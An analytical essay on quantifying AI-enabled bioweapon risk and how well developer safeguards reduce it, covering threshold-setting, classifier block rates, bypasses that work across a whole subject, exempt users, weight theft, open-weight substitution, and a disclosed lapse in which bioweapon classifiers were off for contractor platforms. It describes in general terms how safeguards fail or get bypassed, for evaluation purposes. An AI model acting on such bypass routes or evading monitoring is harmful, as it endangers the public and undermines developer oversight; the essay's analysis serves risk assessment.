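*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting out how likely harm is at each level of severity. A regulator could then set a separate limit for each level. To use invented numbers, it could allow an event with more than 50 deaths once every ten years, but one with more than 10 million deaths only once every million years. With Righetti's values and AI at the threshold, the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 10 million people is about 1 in 1,750, far above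 that invented limit. For more than 100 million deaths, the chance is about 1 in 176,000, or 1 in 17,600 if the five-in-a-thousand tail from the earlier example is correct. Separate limits keep a disagreement about the largest epidemics from changing the estimates for all the others, though they don't settle which figure is right.

### When the least certain number decides the answer

Sceptics object that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous death toll can justify almost anything. Suppose ordinary epidemics kill an average of 1 million people, but there is a small chance that an epidemic kills a billion. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the average rises only to about 1.1 million, but if it is 1 in 100, the average rises to about 11 million. The result therefore depends mostly on the chance of a billion deaths, which is the number we have the least evidence for. Even a complete record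 of a hundred epidemics could hardly distinguish the two cases, since it would contain no such event 99% of the time in the first and 37% of the time in the second.

Raman and colleagues accept much of this. They write that estimates for rare catastrophes "introduce debatable assumptions or must factor in great uncertainties", and may produce a broad range instead of a clear line. Righetti gives the example of two nuclear terrorism researchers, Bunn and Mueller, who used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. Raman and colleagues want thresholds with a margin of safety, supplemented by qualitative judgement, and don't conclude that developers should stop estimating. They prefer "good, not perfect" limits now to exact ones later.

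Leaving out the largest epidemics assumes that their probability is zero, which is also a guess. It is more useful to check whether leaving them out changes the decision. In Righetti's model, a threshold-level AI adds at least 3,900 deaths a year, even with the lowest of the averages that exclude epidemics above 100 million deaths. A regulator who would accept 1,000 extra deaths a year should therefore require safeguards regardless of how likely the largest epidemics are, but one who would accept 10,000 has to take a view on them before deciding.

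The first regulator's conclusion still depends on the attempt rate. If attempts were ten times rarer than Righetti assumes, the 3,900 deaths would become 390, and the case for safeguards would again depend on the largest epidemics. Anthropic argues that expected harm is substantial even if attempts are rare. This argument is the most vulnerable to the sceptics' objection, because it relies more on the size of the worst outcomes as attempts become rarer.

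## How well are the required safeguards assumed to work?

A developer can let millions of people use the model once it has added the safeguards the novice trigger requires. If those safeguards removed only a tenth of the added harm, a developer that took the danger seriously would not be able to release the model.

### The measures and the standard

Anthropic protects models at or near the trigger in four main ways:

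- **Classifiers** are separate AI systems that read requests and answers in real time and block those that would help someone make a weapon.
- **Access controls** let users with a legitimate need, such as drug researchers, work without the classifiers after Anthropic has vetted them.
- **Monitoring** looks for misuse and for bypasses, meaning ways of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for reporting a new bypass and hires firms to watch black markets.
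- **Weight security** protects the numbers that make up a trained model, called its weights. A thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers.

Developers generally combine several such layers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). If classifiers missed 10% of serious misuse and monitoring missed half of the rest, only 5% would get through. But multiplying the rates like this is valid only if the layers fail for different reasons. Monitoring has also become a smaller part of Anthropic's defence. In 2024, the company planned to have classifiers re-examine conversations afterwards as one of its main layers, but by February 2026 it had given this lower priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on.

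Anthropic's policy sets no numerical target for how well the required safeguards must work. In 2025, they had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says a precise target was difficult to set because there were no solid real-world statistics on the risk. The company instead asked whether it had put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It rejected a stricter reading of the standard that would require safeguards to be 100% effective.

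Anthropic's current standard calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree about what makes such an argument good, and would like outside bodies to judge. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is just as open to interpretation.

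### How much of the added risk must safeguards remove?

A risk model can supply the missing number. If a regulator knows how much risk a model adds without safeguards, and how much added risk is tolerable, the share that safeguards must remove is:

**required reduction = 1 − (tolerated addition ÷ addition without safeguards)**

In Righetti's scenario, AI at the threshold raises the chance of an epidemic by about one percentage point a year if nobody adds safeguards. A regulator who chooses to tolerate an increase of only 0.1 point therefore needs safeguards that remove about 90% of the added risk. That tolerance would still allow one extra epidemic every thousand years on average, or about 2,500 expected deaths a year.

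The required reduction changes a great deal with both numbers:

| Addition without safeguards | Reduction needed to stay at 0.1 point | Reduction needed to stay at 0.01 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 point (attempts ten times rarer than Righetti assumes) | None | 90% |
| 0.4 points (forecasters' estimate) | 75% | 97.5% |
| 1 point (Righetti) | 90% | 99% |
| 5 points (attempts rise as much as laboratory success) | 98% | 99.8% |

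The forecasters' estimate is the rise from 0.3% to 0.7% that Parry and colleagues' respondents expected from a fivefold uplift in the laboratory. If the limit is 0.1 percentage points, the same safeguards could be unnecessary in the top row and inadequate in the bottom one, so a developer can't tell whether its safeguards are good enough without knowing which row applies.

Removing 90% of the *risk* also differs from removing 90% of the *help*. In Righetti's model, nearly half of the added risk depends on people making extra attempts. If safeguards reduced the help but not the number of extra attempts, they would have to remove about 94% of the help to remove 90% of the added risk. If they reduced both by the same proportion, about 85% would be enough. Safeguards may therefore achieve more if would-be attackers know about them.

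### Why a block rate is a different number

Developers can measure a block rate, the share of harmful test requests that their classifiers stop. This rate is an average over requests, but the risk comes from a few determined people, so a block rate of 90% doesn't mean that risk has fallen by 90%.

Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests, and every try has the same independent chance of getting through. Someone who asks a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. But a novice who needed thirty answers, and made a hundred tries at each, would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all.

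Real attempts aren't independent, however. A bypass that works for one question may work for most others, so one person may get all thirty answers while thousands get none. Anthropic therefore worries most about bypasses that work across a whole subject without making the answers much worse. A high block rate is weak evidence that no such bypass exists.

In 2025, Anthropic expected effective, publicly known bypasses to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. That suggests a reduction of at least 80% to 90%, but the actual reduction depends on when a novice needs help. Access on 10% of days is nine days over a three-month project. Those nine days may help little if the novice needs advice throughout, but nearly as much as all ninety if most of the benefit comes from a good plan at the start. Anthropic thinks long-term advice matters far more, but says it can't be confident of this.

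So far, the safeguards have worked better than forecast. In February, Anthropic knew of no public bypass of this kind since it introduced the stronger classifiers in May 2025. Testers had privately found some that took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped, though most of these seemed to make the model's answers worse.

In one study, novices used several AI models on biology tasks at a computer, and nearly 90% reported no meaningful barrier to getting relevant information, according to Scale AI. This is better evidence that safeguards don't stop novices from learning biology than that they would fail to stop an attack, because the information had legitimate uses as well as harmful ones, and developers deliberately leave much information of that kind available.

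Blocking more requests would also hinder legitimate users. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is part of an attempt to make a weapon. A classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary requests would then block about 1,000 of them for every harmful request it receives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained a classifier to block far fewer harmless requests while still generally catching harmful ones and research that could be misused. A developer that needs a 99% reduction in risk may have to accept more wrongly blocked requests than one that needs a 75% reduction.

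### People the classifiers don't cover

Classifiers can't reduce the risk from users who are exempt from them. In February, Anthropic allowed one large life-sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions, and it had already given exemptions to a few hundred other people. It also offered a version without required classifiers to US government users with security clearances.

Righetti's model suggests that the 10,000 exemptions add little risk if the people who hold them are typical. If all of them were biologists with Righetti's success and attempt rates, unrestricted AI would raise the chance of an epidemic by about 0.008 percentage points a year, which is 8% of an allowance of 0.1 points. Vetting should lower the figure, but these users also have better access to laboratories than most biologists. Someone who stole an account would get the exemption without being vetted. Anthropic considers such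 misuse unlikely but "not implausible", and expects to grant more exemptions over time.

Theft of the weights is rarer than a bypass but could be much worse, because a developer can fix a bypass but can't recall a model that someone has copied and published. If the chance of this were 1% each year (an invented figure), the chance within five years would be 4.9%. Multiplying that by the full one-point increase in Righetti's scenario gives an expected addition of about 0.05 points, half the allowance, even if the classifiers worked perfectly. Anthropic says its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim.

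### What if attackers use another model?

If one model refuses a request, the user can try a weaker model from the same company. In February, Anthropic still offered several older or smaller models with lighter protections, because it thought they could give attackers little help. The user can also try an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run such a model, so its developer can't enforce classifiers or watch for misuse.

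The availability of unprotected models limits what even perfect safeguards can achieve. Suppose the best protected model would add ten percentage points to novices' laboratory success rate, and an unprotected alternative would add six (both figures are invented). If the protected model refused every harmful request, attackers would use the alternative and keep 60% of the uplift. Safeguards could reduce the uplift by 90% only if the alternative added no more than one percentage point.

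Some evidence suggests that the alternatives aren't far behind, at least on written tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model that newer ones have since replaced, answered 76.9% of questions about laboratory procedures correctly, compared with 79.0% for human experts. But such a score doesn't show how much a model would help a novice in the laboratory, and Active Site's main laboratory result showed no clear benefit from the leading models of the same year. If none of the models helped much, the alternatives mattered little, but they matter much more once an open-weight model can do what the trigger describes.

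### One developer's risk or everyone's?

Substitution makes it hard to say how much risk any one company is responsible for. *Marginal* risk is what one developer's models add to the existing risk from other developers' models. *Absolute* risk is the total from all developers.

The table compares the two. It assumes that any one model would add one percentage point a year without safeguards, that all the models are equally capable, that would-be attackers try every model, and that each set of safeguards independently stops 90% of them.

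| Situation | Total added risk | Added by one protected model | Removed by that model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, protected | 0.10 points | 0.10 points | 0.90 points |
| Three developers, all protected | 0.27 points | 0.08 points | 0.73 points |
| Three developers, one unprotected | 1.00 point | 0 | 0 |

When all three developers have safeguards, an attacker has a 27% chance of getting past at least one set (1 − 0.9³). Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds less than 0.1 point, but together the three models add nearly three times that limit. To keep the total at 0.1 point, each company would have to stop about 96.5% of attackers instead of 90%.

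In the bottom row, a protected company adds no risk, but its safeguards don't prevent any either, because attackers can use the unprotected model. By the marginal measure, the company could remove its safeguards without increasing the risk. If every company reasoned this way about the others, nobody would have safeguards. But under a purely absolute standard, a careful company would fail because of a rival it can't control.

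Anthropic changed its approach in 2026 partly for this reason. Its earlier policy promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that the risk from the whole industry matters more. If careful companies paused while others continued, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It has promised to try to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same.

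Switching to a marginal measure changes the baseline. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report counted the harm that AI added compared with the tools of 2023. A marginal measure compares Anthropic's models with everything other developers offer today. If rivals' models improve, Anthropic's marginal risk can fall even though attackers have become more capable.

Anthropic also uses "absolute" in a narrower sense than in the table. In its risk reports, absolute risk is the risk the industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's, which roughly matches the middle row. If even one equally capable competitor has much weaker safeguards, the actual total risk could be closer to the bottom row, and neither of Anthropic's measures would reflect that.

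### What forecasters expect of safeguards

Williams and colleagues made the most direct attempt to estimate what safeguards would achieve. They asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants revised their answers for thirteen scenarios about what AI could do, and also considered how safeguards would change the risk if AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus.

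| Scenario | Experts' median estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make the virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

AI adds 0.95 percentage points in the second row and only 0.1 in the third, so the safeguards remove about 89% of the increase. That is almost exactly what a limit of 0.1 point requires. (Because this compares medians, it needn't match any one expert's view.)

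However, the 89% estimate depends on measures by both AI companies and governments, which they have only partly adopted. The experts had to assume that developers hadn't published the weights of the most capable models and had taken measures against bypasses, and that major economies legally required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Open-weight models are widely available, and the new American screening rules apply only to federally funded researchers.

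The experts all reported expertise in biosecurity, laboratory biology or both, but resistance to bypasses is a question of computer security, which is outside those fields. Most of them had also underestimated AI. They thought it wouldn't match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 already did when the researchers checked in April 2025. This is a reason to treat the 89% as a rough guess, though it doesn't show that the experts were too optimistic about safeguards.

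### Anthropic's ratings in February and August

In February, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating for marginal and absolute risk. It was unsure whether its best models had reached the novice threshold, but concluded that its safeguards met the standard either way.

Six months later, Anthropic found that this rating had been too favourable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed in its August risk report that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers had not covered the platforms on which contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers to help train it. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, but many of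 those firms' checks could not have stopped even a novice attacker.

The same error turned off both the classifiers and the records that later reviewers would have used. Because the two layers failed together, multiplying their separate failure rates would have made the protection look much better than it was.

Afterwards, Anthropic had an AI model search everything the contractors had written. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people ask for harmful content to test a model. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both good and bad uses.

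This is fairly reassuring but leaves some doubt. Real misuse would be hardest to recognise among the test exercises, where everyone asks for harmful content. Finding nothing in a random sample of 30 of the 378 conversations is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 35 bad ones among the 378. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But there were about 2,700 exchanges per person on average, so a contractor could have learned a good deal from many short conversations.

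Righetti's attempt rates are a separate reason to think harm was unlikely. If the contractors were typical science graduates with access to helpful AI, the chance that any of them made a serious attempt in those eleven months was about 1 in 360. The chance would be higher if someone had taken the job to get access without classifiers.

In another, smaller failure, a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which ran without biological classifiers for about two weeks while they had access. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

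Anthropic now rates the February risk as "low" instead of "very low". The models and attackers were the same as before, so the rating changed only because the company learned that the safeguards had covered less than it believed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) says the current rating is also low but not negligible, and finds it reasonable for now. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

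Neither rating for known weapons comes with a probability, but the August report suggests what "low" might mean. Anthropic had rated the danger from *novel* weapons low in February, and thezvi reports a high-end estimate for it of a 1-in-50 chance of catastrophe per decade, or about 0.2% a year. If "low" can include a risk that high, it covers twice the 0.1 point that required a 90% reduction in Righetti's scenario. The comparison is loose, because the estimate covers the whole danger from novel weapons, not only what AI adds. But few regulators would call a 0.2% annual risk low if an attack would kill as many people as COVID-19, since that would mean about 40,000 expected deaths a year.

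Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". Thezvi considers this the right thing to worry about, and simple arithmetic supports the concern. Suppose safeguards stop 95% of misuse wherever they operate, but 5% of would-be attackers find a route the safeguards don't cover. The share of misuse that succeeds almost doubles, from 5% to 9.75%. If the safeguards stopped 99%, the same gap would raise the share from 1% to about 6%. As the classifiers improve, more of the remaining risk comes from places where they aren't switched on.
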